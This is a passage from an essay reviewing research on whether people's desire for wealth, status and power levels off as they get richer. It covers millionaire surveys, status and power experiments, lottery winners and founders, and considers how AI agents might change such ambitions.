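The last row is the hardest to explain. The typical millionaire in this survey earned about as much as the employees who scored 4.6, and more than a third of the millionaires reported incomes under $50,000, so higher income doesn't explain their greater satisfaction. The wealth itself might, since people with several million dollars in savings can stop worrying about bills or leave a job they dislike. Killingsworth's earlier study partly supports this, as people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. But the difference could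 also come from age, marriage, nationality or who agrees to answer a bank's survey. Killingsworth doubts that money alone explains so large a gap.

### How much more a millionaire wants

Donnelly and colleagues analysed two surveys of millionaires, covering 4,155 people in all, that Ledbury Research conducted for a large financial institution in 2012 and 2013. Comparing millionaires with one another avoids some of the problems above, and the differences between wealth levels were small. In the first survey, the lowest wealth group had $1.5m to $2.9m and the highest had $15m or more, but average life satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 across the groups. In the second, average happiness ranged from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10. People were noticeably happier only above about $8m in one survey and $10m in the other.

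Life satisfaction differed less among millionaires than it would have if it followed the same logarithmic line as among employees. Suppose that the lowest earners in Killingsworth's comparison made about $20,000 a year and scored 4.1, while those on $100,000 scored 4.6. On that line, a sevenfold difference, roughly that between the bottom and top groups of millionaires, would add about 0.6 points. The actual difference was less than a third of that. This is only a rough check, because income and wealth aren't the same thing, but it suggests that satisfaction rises more slowly among the rich than the line implies, without quite levelling off.

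Millionaires who had earned more of their wealth were slightly happier than those who had inherited it or married into it. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that people may value wealth more when they have worked for it, but other differences between people who build fortunes and people who inherit them could also explain the result.

The second survey also asked how much richer respondents would have to be to move up one point on the ten-point happiness scale. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was that no increase would change their happiness. Another 22.3% said they would need twice as much wealth, and 18.4% said 50% more. The survey then asked how much wealth they would need to reach a "perfect 10", and 26.8% said ten times as much, 24.5% five times as much and 23.2% twice as much. The answers to both questions were similar however wealthy people already were.

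The second set of answers comes from only some of the rich people surveyed. The survey skipped everyone who had rated their happiness at 9 or 10, and everyone who had just said that no amount of money would raise it by a point. Those who remained were, by their own account, not yet very happy and able to become happier with more money, so naturally most of them named a large sum. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence that the rich never have enough than people often assume. Even the answer that no increase would help is ambiguous, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, since it could come from someone who has enough or from someone who thinks that no realistic sum would do.

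It is still striking that the answers didn't depend on wealth. Someone with $1.5m who says she needs ten times as much is thinking of $15m, while someone with $15m who gives the same answer is thinking of $150m. The obvious explanation is that people raise their target as they approach it. Another is that happiness depends on the logarithm of wealth. If so, gaining another point of happiness always requires multiplying wealth by the same amount, whether a person starts from $1m or $100m, and people at different levels of wealth can give the same answer without anyone's target moving.

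The happiness scores count against that second explanation. If doubling a fortune added a point, people with $10m or more should have been at least two points happier than those with $1m to $1.9m, but they were at most about a third of a point happier. So the millionaires who expected that much from a doubling either overestimated what money would do for them or would soon have got used to it. In both cases they could double their wealth, be about as happy as before, and still believe that the next doubling would make them happier.

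### Getting richer and being rich

Nearly all of these studies compare different people at one time rather than following the same people from poverty to wealth. Happiness may itself raise income, for instance if happier people get promoted more often, and good health or a stable family could raise both. The straight line in Killingsworth's data therefore doesn't show how one person's happiness would change as her income rose.

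Lottery winners are a better test, because luck decides who gets the money. The early evidence that Donnelly and colleagues review is limited. A 1978 study of 22 winners, who had received about $480,000 on average, found them no happier than their neighbours and less able to enjoy ordinary pleasures such as seeing friends. A later study followed 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average. They were under more strain in the year of the win, but two years later their well-being had improved slightly. Neither study provides much evidence about people with $100m.

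Psychologists call the tendency to return to an earlier level of happiness hedonic adaptation. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) describes how people get used to higher incomes while their expectations and desires rise too. Adaptation isn't always complete, since unemployment and marriage can change people's well-being for a long time. But if it is nearly complete for money, someone surveyed after getting rich will report being about as satisfied as before, and someone asked beforehand what sum would be enough will later revise her answer. Few of the people who named $10m in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery can ever have had that much money.

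*Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) began the debate over what is now called the Easterlin Paradox. Richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but countries don't seem to get happier in the long run as they grow richer. O’Connor (2026) defends this claim in *The Easterlin Paradox* with data from up to 123 countries. For example, income per person in Nigeria more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. Brazil's income more than doubled, but its life satisfaction rose only modestly.

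In the largest effect found in these data, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. O'Connor describes this effect as small. But a century of such growth would leave people only about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise have been, and one point on a ten-point scale would be a large gain for that increase, much larger than any difference in happiness among the millionaires. The evidence for the paradox comes from the other estimates, in which long-run growth makes no reliable difference to happiness.

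Other researchers dispute even that. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) studied 33 European countries and found that people's everyday emotions and life satisfaction tended to improve within countries as the economy grew. O'Connor would probably answer that this reflects economic recovery rather than long-term growth. Happiness falls in recessions and rises again afterwards, so it moves with the economy over a few years even if the two are unrelated over several decades.

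If the paradox is real, its causes matter more here than the result itself. One explanation is that people's standards rise, whether they compare themselves with their own past or with richer neighbours. This implies that wants grow with income, so people in a society made far richer by AI might feel no closer to having enough. Other explanations are that growth brings pollution and congestion, or weakens trust between people. These don't imply that wants grow, since people could be satisfied with their possessions but unhappy about these other effects of growth.

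### Happiness as a poor guide to ambition

Even if researchers established that happiness stops rising at $200,000 a year, that wouldn't show that people stop seeking more money at that point. People pursue wealth for security, for their children, for a cause or to beat a competitor, and may continue even when they know it won't make them happier. Conversely, a person who becomes a little happier with every raise may still turn down a promotion because she would rather be at home in the evening.

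Killingsworth's 2021 study shows that wanting and enjoying are only loosely related. He asked people how far they thought money was a sign of success in life. Those who thought so most strongly were less happy on average, and they didn't seem to be happier than others at any income. If they wanted to earn more only to feel better, they would have good reason to give up this belief. But a higher income made more difference to their happiness than to other people's, so at any given moment they had more to gain from the next raise.

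People also differ greatly in how much they gain from more income. Killingsworth asked people how important money was to them and compared those well above the average with those well below it. The link between income and happiness was more than four times as steep in the first group as in the second, where it was close to flat. The gentle straight line for the whole population combines people who gain a good deal from each doubling of income with people who gain almost nothing, so a single estimate of how fast marginal utility falls describes neither group well. This agrees with the lottery survey, where most people wanted a limited sum and a minority wanted as much as they could get.

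Among these employees, people who thought money was more important had only slightly higher household incomes, with a correlation of 0.12. The link could be much stronger among people who found companies or manage large fortunes, because they have more freedom to keep going or stop, but a sample with about 400 people above $500,000 a year can't show whether it is.

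## Experiments on relative standing, status and power

Someone who cares about rank should be willing to give something up for it. Researchers have looked for that willingness in hypothetical choices, laboratory groups and the salary records of a large university, and most find that people care how they compare with others. Fewer have tested whether the desire for high rank fades once people have it, though that matters more for whether ambition levels off.

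### Choosing between two worlds

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that asked 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds in which a dollar buys the same amount.

| | You earn | Others earn |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer but ahead | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Richer but behind | $100,000 | $200,000 |

About half chose to be ahead, at the cost of half their income.

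Solnick and Hemenway asked similar questions about other goods. Respondents cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in vacation time, which fits Frank's claim that people compete more over houses than over holidays. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes these results and a 2005 follow-up, in which health and safety were among the goods where rank mattered least. Age, gender and income did not significantly affect the answers in the follow-up. If people lost interest in rank as they became comfortable, richer respondents should have chosen it less often, although few of them can have been very rich.

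Other surveys have mostly produced similar results, including when researchers repeated the questions in France. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found in a random sample of Swedes that income and cars were highly positional while leisure was not. Evidence from developing and formerly communist countries is more mixed, perhaps because a neighbour's success there can be a sign that one's own prospects are improving.

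Some people may have chosen the poorer world less for the rank than for access to good schools, which Frank gives as a practical reason to compete over houses.

Economists often summarise such answers with the degree of positionality, written γ. In a common version, a person's utility is ln(own income) − γ × ln(others' average income). If γ is 0, she ignores other people's incomes, and if it is 1, only the ratio between her income and theirs matters to her. The two worlds are equally good for her when γ = ln 2/ln 8 = 1/3, so about half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents had a γ above 1/3.

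A positive γ isn't enough to make anyone's ambition open-ended. If all incomes double, a person with a γ of 0.5 gains half as much utility as she would if only hers doubled, so economic growth satisfies her less. But another dollar of her own adds the same utility whatever γ is and however much her neighbours have. She therefore stops working for more at the same income as someone who doesn't compare herself with her neighbours. Comparison raises her ambition only if a neighbour's gain makes her own next dollar more valuable, and a choice between two worlds can't show whether it does.

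The choice also doesn't show how far ahead people want to be. The University of Vermont, where Solnick taught, summed up a later survey of hers as "just ahead of the Joneses". If people want only a small lead, their goal would rise as others gained more, but it would stay close to what others have.

### Neighbours' earnings and colleagues' pay

*Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), by Erzo Luttmer, combined interviews with thousands of Americans, held in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, with data on average earnings where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness by about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. The relationship held when Luttmer followed the same people over time, and it was stronger among those who spent more time with their neighbours.

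Taken at face value, Luttmer's estimates mean that if everyone in an area got the same raise, they would be about as happy as before. That would help explain the Easterlin Paradox. But unhappiness about a neighbour's income may lead someone to work harder, move away or put up with it.

In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez tested how people respond to learning what their colleagues earn. A newspaper had put the salaries of University of California employees online. The researchers emailed a random selection of staff at three campuses about the website, then surveyed staff a few days later and received about 6,400 replies. Among people paid less than the median for their department and occupation, those who had received the email were less satisfied with their pay and their jobs and more likely to say they would look for another job. The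 email made no difference among people paid more than the median. Rank within the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

This asymmetry matters because disliking being behind has very different consequences from enjoying being ahead. For the woman with the exponential curve, the effort of earning $1m lowers her utility by 0.25, or by 0.0025 with an AI agent. Her neighbour has $50m. Suppose she also minds the comparison, and each million of difference is worth 0.1 to her.

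| What she cares about | Stops before the agent | Stops with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own consumption | $1.4m | $6.0m |
| Also dislikes each million she is behind | $1.9m | $50m |
| Also enjoys each million she is ahead | $1.9m | Never |

Without the agent, catching up isn't worth the effort for either the woman in the middle row or the one in the bottom row, so nobody could tell them apart. With the agent, both catch up, but the woman in the middle row stops there while the other keeps going. The university's staff resemble the woman in the middle row, which moderately supports the idea that ambition levels off. However, in a group of people who only dislike being behind, whoever wants the most for some other reason eventually sets the level for everyone, so one person with an open-ended goal can keep the rest striving for more.

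### Paying more when others go without

Experiments on exclusive goods give some support to the bottom row of the table. Imas and Kristof Madarász started from a model in which a person wants something more if other people want it and can't have it. In their experiments, subjects were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some people, picked at random, would have no chance to get it. The subjects were anonymous, so they couldn't show off, and the exclusion was random, so it wasn't a sign of quality. Imas concludes that people simply like having what others don't.

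In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas had people bid for physical art prints and varied how much AI had reportedly contributed to them. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print just 21% more. Imas thinks people regard anything AI has made as reproducible, however many copies are said to exist.

An AI agent may therefore be bad at making exclusive things, at least while buyers know or suspect that an AI made them. It could still be very useful to a collector who needs to earn money to outbid others.

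A doubled bid for one product is limited evidence about lifelong ambition, though. Imas describes what people would pay before they owned the product, so the experiments show how strongly exclusion affects demand at one moment. They don't test whether owning exclusive things reduces the wish for more of them. Someone who has the only copy of a print may be content with it for years, or may soon want the only copy of another.

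### High status or higher status

Respect differs from income and possessions because only other people can give it. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed studies from psychology, economics, public health and other fields, and found that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them. People watch closely for changes in their standing, prefer groups in which it is higher, and react strongly to threats to it. These patterns held across cultures, ages, genders and personalities.

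Critics of this view pointed out that income and power only weakly predict happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that neither is the same as status. People defer to a respected person voluntarily, usually in the hope of help or advice, but to a powerful person because they have to. They respect someone for her income only if she earns more than they do.

The review makes a good case that nearly everyone wants status. People could still reach a point where they have enough, since hunger is also a fundamental motive and people stop eating when they are full. Whether they do depends a lot on whether they want to be respected or to be respected more than others, because only the second desire is zero-sum.

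Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, ran two studies to separate these wishes. For a laboratory experiment, they recruited students in groups of five, and 226 took part successfully. The students filled in questionnaires, saw what they believed were their group's scores on personality and on recognising emotions, and rated one another's status from 1 to 7. The researchers then gave each student invented results, which said that the group had rated them either 6 or 4 and that the other members had received either 6 or 4 on average. They then measured each student's mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

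Students felt better when their own rating was high and when the others' ratings were low. Their own rating and the others' ratings each accounted for about 6 or 7% of the variation in well-being. Students who were the only ones in their group with a 6 felt about 0.37 standard deviations better than students in groups where everyone had a 6, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the students cared only about relative status.

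That goes too far, because with fewer than sixty students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation, about as large as the one it found for standing alone at the top. The researchers had also told the students that the ratings would decide who led a later group exercise. A student rated 6 among 4s had more reason to expect to lead than one rated 6 among 6s, so some of the effect of relative ratings on mood may have come from the prospect of leading.

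In the other study, Anderson and Hildreth asked 715 Americans on the website Mechanical Turk which of two groups they would rather belong to. In the highly respected group, the respondent's own status would be 5 out of 7 and the others' would average 6. In the less respected group, the others' status would average 4, and each respondent was shown one of seven values for their own.

| Own status in the less respected group (others average 4) | Chose it | Expected to be happier in it |
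|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 4.75 | 66% | 70% |
| 4.50 | 64% | 62% |
| 4.08 | 53% | 59% |
| 3.67 | 44% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 31% | 37% |
| 3.33 | 27% | 29% |

The average γ was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.56, so absolute and relative status mattered about equally. When Anderson and Hildreth asked instead where people would be happier, the average was 0.56.

The individual rows are more informative than the average. In the top row, a respondent's own status was 5 in either group, yet a quarter still chose the group whose other members were more respected than they were. Some may have liked the idea of distinguished company. In the bottom three rows, respondents would have been below average in both groups, so choosing the less respected one only left them less far behind. The share choosing it falls fairly steadily from row to row, with no obvious break at the point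 where respondents stop being ahead. With only about a hundred people per row, chance could hide a modest break, but there is little sign that respondents placed special value on being ahead.

The largest lead on offer was one point, so someone who wants to be slightly more respected than her colleagues would have given the same answers as someone who wants to be the most admired person alive.

People may also understate how much they want status. *Be careful what you wish for* reports five preregistered studies in which people gave less status to those who seemed to want it badly, mainly because they thought them selfish. The penalty was smaller for those who also seemed to care about others. Anderson and Hildreth suspect that a wish not to look competitive explains why their online respondents seemed less competitive than their students.

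### Wanting more after getting some

*The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020) found, in five studies of about 6,400 people, that those with higher status in their own social groups were more motivated to have high status. So were people whom the researchers had randomly assigned to a high-status position, which suggests that the position itself was at least part of the cause. The main explanation the researchers found was confidence, since people with high status were surer that they could gain or keep it.

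If confidence is the reason, ordinary people's ambitions are modest partly because their prospects are. Someone who has never expected to run anything larger than a shop may not have decided that a shop is enough. Capable AI agents could make much larger goals seem realistic to her, and her ambitions might then grow before her wealth did.

Studies of wealth give a similar result. *The more you have, the more you want?* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2020) reports five studies of social class. Among more than 1,000 Americans, those who had higher incomes or placed themselves in a higher class agreed more with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". The same pattern appeared in the World Values Survey, among over 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

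People with higher incomes may want money more because people who want money more earn more of it. To test for this, Wang and colleagues invited people to start a new life in an imaginary society called Bimboola and randomly assigned them to be wealthy or less wealthy. The wealthy group chose among mansions, sports cars and trips such as a two-week luxury skiing holiday in Switzerland. The other group chose among shabby houses, cheap old cars and trips such as half a day of window-shopping. Afterwards, the wealthy group reported a stronger desire for wealth. They also agreed more with statements such as "My wealth defines who I am", which accounted for the difference in desire between the groups.

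It is hard to know how far results from the fictional society of Bimboola apply to real wealth. A participant who has just spent several minutes choosing a sports car is thinking about luxury, and that alone may lead her to say she wants to be wealthy. Her imaginary fortune also gives her none of the things that might satisfy someone with real wealth, such as a paid-off mortgage.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Bain and Bongiorno, who found that socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference to who wanted unlimited money, and that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants. But the questions were different. A woman with $10m who agrees that she would like to be wealthy may mean that she wants $100m, or that she wants to go on having $10m. Questions about wanting high status have the same ambiguity. So "having more, wanting more" may often mean that people who have more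 want to keep it, which is a much less ambitious wish, although Hobbes thought people often need more just to keep what they have.

*Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) reports two experiments, with 321 and 596 people, in which greater inequality made people want more wealth and status. The same relationship held among 141,477 people in 73 countries and regions, independently of how rich the society was. Lower-class people responded to inequality mainly with a wish to improve their lives, while upper-class people were more concerned with how they compared with others. General economic growth could satisfy lower-class people's wish for a better life. But if AI makes everyone richer while widening the gaps at the top, upper-class people could become more concerned with how they compare.

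### Power and autonomy

Unlike status, power lets a person make others comply. The best evidence that the desire for power can be satisfied comes from nine studies that Joris Lammers and colleagues published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. Power can give someone both influence over other people and autonomy, meaning freedom from their influence. The researchers measured these two aspects separately in some studies and manipulated them in others. People wanted power more when they associated it with autonomy, whereas associating it with influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy reduced their desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

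This result is much more hopeful than those of the status studies because autonomy, unlike rank, isn't zero-sum. Two people can both be free of a boss, and someone who wants power only to gain that freedom can fully achieve her goal.

Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011) argued in *Power and Choice* that power and choice both serve a need for personal control, so each can partly replace the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* summarises their results as showing that people without power clamour for choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power. In one experiment, people who imagined being an employee were more willing than those who imagined being a boss to travel further or wait longer for a shop with more options.

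Lammers also worked on a survey that included people in real positions of authority. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports that researchers mailed a questionnaire to highly educated readers of the Dutch magazine *Intermediair* and received about a thousand replies. The desire for power was no stronger among people in senior positions than among people with no management role. Managers should have wanted more power if it were addictive and less if it were fully satisfying. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so both effects could be present and cancel out, for instance if ambitious people become managers and then want power less.

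Economists who measured how much people would pay for power got results that fit less well with Lammers's view. Pikulina (2017) and a co-author designed a laboratory game in which people could accept a lower payoff to decide what others received. A substantial share did so, though the power brought them no other benefit. They valued it more when they determined others' outcomes directly, and its value to them also depended on how much discretion they had. *Allure of Power* (2025) also reports an experiment in which many subjects valued power over others for itself. Earlier economic experiments had shown that people like to make their own decisions even when this doesn't pay, but most had not studied control over other people.

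These subjects already had as much autonomy as a laboratory allows, and they still paid for influence. Lammers and colleagues can reply that paying a little for an hour's entertainment isn't the desire for power they studied, which concerned the positions people hope to hold in life. Both sets of results could come from a population in which most people want to be left alone and a minority enjoy being in charge, and mainly the minority would apply for the job.

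People who seek power to gain autonomy may also keep seeking it if power doesn't give them autonomy. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) found that having a lot of influence over others was not associated with having a lot of autonomy. A founder who takes investors' money to build a larger company may gain thousands of employees but lose the final say over her own decisions. If she responds by trying to grow the company until she can ignore her investors, she may spend the rest of her career pursuing power, even though her wish for autonomy is finite.

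### From students to billionaires

The subjects of these studies were mostly students, employees and members of online panels, and hardly any were rich or ran anything large. Except in Luttmer's interviews, which were several years apart, the researchers usually measured effects within minutes or days. Lottery winners and others get used to large changes in their lives, so a wish that grows in the first minutes of being rich could fade over the years. The calming effect of autonomy could also fade.

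The habit of comparing oneself with people nearby is probably the finding that applies best to the very rich. Luttmer's subjects compared themselves with people in their area, and the university staff with colleagues in the same department and occupation. Nothing suggests that this habit stops at some level of wealth. By Anderson, Hildreth and Howland's account, a person with $10bn gets no extra respect for it from others who have as much. They also cite a 1954 study of a university research group in which status depended mainly on technical skill, not income. If the heads of AI laboratories judge one another in the same way, a better model would greatly raise their standing, and a larger fortune would add little. They would then want more computing power and researchers for the sake of status, even if they had lost interest in money.

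It is harder to say whether people at the top want status or power unusually badly. Anderson and Hildreth found no consistent link between personality and how competitive people were about status. The one exception in their online study was that people who said they wanted status more were somewhat more likely to choose relative status. The odds rose by about 30% for each point on a questionnaire scale. But small differences can matter when very few people reach the top. Suppose ambition and success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of only 0.12, the same as Killingsworth found between the importance people attach to money and their household income. The most successful person in a million would then be, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations more ambitious than the typical person, or more ambitious than about 72% of the population. With a correlation of 0.5, that figure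 would be about 99%.

The data on the Dutch managers suggest the correlation is low, at least in ordinary management. Promotion there depends on many things besides wanting it, such as seniority and being pleasant to work with. Founding a company takes more initiative, so the correlation is probably higher among founders, though no experiment described here measured it.

Lammers's results suggest that a billionaire with a private fortune and no company to run should have little reason to seek more if autonomy is what she wanted, because she already has nearly all the autonomy that money can buy. The head of an AI laboratory, by contrast, may answer to a board, investors and regulators, and she may have to change her plans when a rival releases a new model. She could keep pursuing a larger lead even if she wanted only to be free of these constraints.

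AI agents might help satisfy a wish for autonomy directly. A person with capable agents can carry out a project without persuading a manager to approve it or employees to join it, so she may no longer need a senior position to do what she wants. But the subjects who paid to decide what others received valued power over people, and directing software may not be much of a substitute for that.

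## What people do after they become rich

What people do with money is a useful check on what they tell researchers, because working less, selling a company or giving away a fortune means giving something up, while saying that one has enough does not. The check is imperfect because people work, save and give for several reasons at once.

### Lottery winners

Researchers have tracked how much lottery winners work after they win, as well as how happy they are. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age for up to ten years. They compared players within groups whose members had the same chance of each prize, so only luck determined how much each received. One group was 1,509 people who had each won a single prize in the same draw of a savings lottery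 in December 1990.

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to study 90,731 Americans who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery. It compared them with people who won in later years, whose earnings had followed the same trend before the first group won.

| Average effect over the next five years | Sweden | United States |
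|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly earnings per $100 won | $1.07 | $2.29 |
| Fall in the share of winners working, per $100,000 won | 1.4 points | 3.7 points |

Swedes who won about $140,000 in a lottery earned roughly 5.5% less each year, mainly because they worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Only about two in a hundred of these winners stopped working because of the prize. Americans reacted more strongly, but a $100,000 prize still led only about four winners in a hundred to stop working. Golosov and colleagues found that the difference between American and European winners remains when researchers measure earnings and prizes the same way.

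Working less after a win is a sign of diminishing marginal utility. If another dollar were worth as much to people after the win as before it, they would have no reason to give up pay for free time. But the studies can't show whether utility has a ceiling or a satiation point, because people with any of the curves described earlier would work less.

The stopping rules used earlier predict a much larger reaction than winners show. They assume that every hour of work is equally tiresome, so a person works until she reaches a fixed income and then stops. Each dollar of yearly income from a prize would then replace a dollar of pay, and a large enough prize would end work altogether. Among the American winners, an extra dollar a year from the prize reduced household earnings by only about 52 cents, or 42 cents after tax. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues fitted a model to their data and estimated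 an after-tax reduction of roughly 13 cents.

The most likely reason is that some hours of work are more tiresome than others. Suppose a person's first hour is no burden, and the burden of each further hour rises in proportion to the hours already worked. With logarithmic utility, she responds to a small windfall by working less, giving up 50 cents of pay for each dollar she receives. If the windfall brings in ten times her old salary every year, she still works about a tenth of her old hours, because those hours are so little burden to her. Someone who enjoys her job might keep all her hours even if she had no use for the pay.

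The size of the reaction is therefore weak evidence of how fast the value of money falls. With Layard and colleagues' curvature of 1.26, the American result would follow if the burden of an extra hour rose by about 1.8% for each 1% increase in hours, and the Swedish result would follow if it rose by about 8%. Swedes may value money just as Americans do but have found it harder to change their hours, or minded their usual hours less. Most Swedes also retire at about 65 because of how the pension system works, and winners over 50 were not significantly more likely to draw a pension.

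People also keep jobs for reasons other than wanting more wealth, such as company, routine or the respect of colleagues. The American figures partly fit this. Lottery winners from the top quarter of incomes cut their earnings by about $3.10 for every $100 won, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter, but they were less than half as likely to stop working completely. Well-paid jobs may be more pleasant to do part-time, and a modest prize may not be enough to replace the salary.

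But most of these winners did not become rich. The median American prize was about $44,000 per adult after tax, and only about one in ten exceeded $200,000. Winners of more than $1m reduced their yearly earnings by less than $1 for every $100 won. At that rate, a $2m prize would lower earnings by less than $20,000 a year, in a sample whose average wage had been about $34,500. Golosov and colleagues point out that the rate has to fall for the largest prizes, because earnings can't fall below zero.

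Few winners used the money to start large projects, either. Income from self-employment fell in both countries, and in Sweden it fell by a larger percentage than wages. If many ordinary employees had large projects in mind and lacked only the money, more of the winners should have started them.

These winners had to choose between money and time, though, and AI agents could make that choice much easier. An employee who takes Fridays off loses a day's pay, but someone whose agents run her business can take Fridays off and keep the income. The lottery studies show that people want more free time as they get richer, but not how much wealth they would accept if it took none of their time.

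### Owners who want to stay small

Business owners have more freedom than employees to choose whether to keep growing, because employees can rarely get a larger job whenever they like. The best evidence in *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) on what owners want comes from a survey that screened 31,845 Americans and found 1,214 who were starting a firm. Given a choice between two descriptions of the firm's future, about 24% wanted it to be "as large as possible", and the rest preferred "a size I can manage myself or with a few key employees".

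Their expectations were just as modest. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years, and only 10% expected more than 29. About 24% wanted the largest possible firm, so more than half of that group must have expected to employ 29 people or fewer. Many of them probably took "as large as possible" to mean the largest size a firm like theirs was likely to reach.

About half of these founders said they started a business for reasons such as being their own boss, choosing their hours or enjoying the work. About 41% cited a good idea or a new product, and only 34% wanted to generate income. Each founder could give up to two reasons. The answers fit Lammers's finding that people want power mostly for autonomy, because a self-employed plumber already has no boss, and hiring a hundred employees would not make her freer.

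The founders answered before they had succeeded, so their ambitions might have grown afterwards, as Anderson and colleagues found with status. Among the 162 whose businesses still had revenue four years later, 28% had wanted the largest possible firm at the start, only slightly more than in the whole sample. This limited evidence suggests that the businesses that survive don't mostly belong to the most ambitious founders.

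Firms that grow do more to concentrate resources in a few hands than firms that stay small. Hurst and Pugsley report that firms with fewer than 20 employees made up about 90% of American firms with paid staff in 2007, but only about 20% of employment and 15% of sales. An owner who wants to stay small therefore usually controls few resources, even if she could have built a larger firm.

An owner who says in the survey that she wants a firm she can manage herself is limiting how many people she will supervise, but she hasn't said how many customers or how much profit would be enough. If AI agents could handle bookkeeping, scheduling and sales, a firm that she could manage herself might be many times larger. The survey can't distinguish owners who would then expand their firms, because they mainly dislike managing people, from those who wouldn't, because they like their work as it is.

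For some owners, continuing to work after they become rich may be a way of enjoying their wealth. Chicago Booth's *Many Entrepreneurs Don’t Need Subsidies* describes a later model by Hurst and Pugsley in which owning a small business is a luxury that wealthier people are more likely to choose. For example, a retired banker who opens a vineyard and works there every day might be spending money for the chance to work.

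### After selling a company

A founder who sells her company gets a large sum and loses her main occupation on the same day, so what she does next is unusually informative. In *Income and Tax Consequences of Selling Ownership Stakes*, Moon and Wu (2026) used Canadian tax records to compare major shareholders who sold their entire stakes in private companies with similar owners who sold later. The sellers worked less and earned lower wages on average. Moon and Wu found no evidence that sellers of any age or in any sector went on to start one firm after another, and they describe the sellers as enjoying a "quiet life".

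Technology founders seem more restless. In *The Dynamics of Entrepreneurial Careers in High-Tech Ventures*, Cumming, Walz and Werth traced 243 founders who had left venture-backed startups, more than half of them in California.

| What they did next | Founders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Founded another company | 50 | 21% |
| Invested in other people's startups | 30 | 12% |
| Did both | 11 | 5% |
| Took a job | 136 | 56% |
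| Listed no activity | 16 | 7% |

Only 16 of the founders who left their startups may have chosen something like a quiet life, and a blank entry on a public profile doesn't prove that they did. But leaving a startup doesn't mean a founder got rich from it. Some of the firms had failed and others were still private, so many founders who took a job may have needed the salary.

Founders whose company had gone public were about 35 percentage points more likely to found another company or invest in one, although only six of the companies had gone public. Founders whose companies sold for a high multiple of the money invested were also more likely to stay active, mainly as investors, but were not significantly more likely to start another company. Success may have given these founders the money to invest in startups without making them more ambitious. Investing also takes much less time than running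 a company, so a founder who now backs a few startups may be working much less than before.

Each company a founder had previously started also raised the chance that she would stay in entrepreneurship by almost nine percentage points. Cumming and colleagues think there may be a type of person who founds companies repeatedly. The typical Canadian seller and the typical technology founder may therefore be different kinds of people from the start, because investors look for founders who want to build something very large, and most private companies have no such investors.

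Both studies leave out owners who never sell, the group that matters most among owners of very large companies. An owner who feels she has enough can accept an offer and leave, so people who sell are probably more easily satisfied than those who refuse. Moon and Wu's comparison with later sellers addresses differences in timing, but it can't show what someone who turned down every offer would do with the proceeds.

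### Why the rich keep saving

Ordinary people who come into money save most of it to spend later. Golosov and colleagues calculated that lottery winners could have spread their prizes evenly over the rest of their lives by drawing an average of about $7,500 a year. The winners actually drew about $8,300 a year, according to an estimate based on the investment income they reported. Swedes who won monthly payments cut their work about as much as those who won lump sums, so both groups seem to have planned to spend the money over their lifetimes.

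Very rich people don't use up their money. If someone has $1bn that earns 5% a year after inflation and spends $10m a year, she has about $2.3bn after twenty years. To spend the whole return, she would have to spend $50m a year, or about $137,000 a day, and she would still have the original $1bn when she died.

In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), the economist Christopher Carroll argued that models in which people save only for their own later spending can't account for how much wealth the richest households keep. He thought the simplest explanation was that people value wealth as an end in itself, or that unspent wealth brings them something else, such as status or power. Either motive would have the same effect on their behavior.

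A simple version of his idea shows why this would affect the rich much more than others. Suppose a person spends c million dollars of her lifetime wealth and keeps s million. The marginal utility of spending is 1/c², as on the reciprocal curve, while the marginal utility of unspent wealth is 1/(s + 1), which falls more slowly. She spends until the two are equal, which happens when c² = s + 1.

| Lifetime wealth | Spends | Share spent |
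|---|---|---|
| $1m | $1.0m | 100% |
| $10m | $2.9m | 29% |
| $100m | $9.6m | 10% |
| $1,000m | $31m | 3% |

This person's preferences are the same at $1m and $1bn, but she seems to have no interest in wealth for its own sake at $1m and to care about little else at $1bn. The value of unspent wealth in this example has no ceiling, so she would always welcome more. If rich people are like her, evidence that their spending levels off would not show whether their ambition does, because they no longer want money mainly to spend it.

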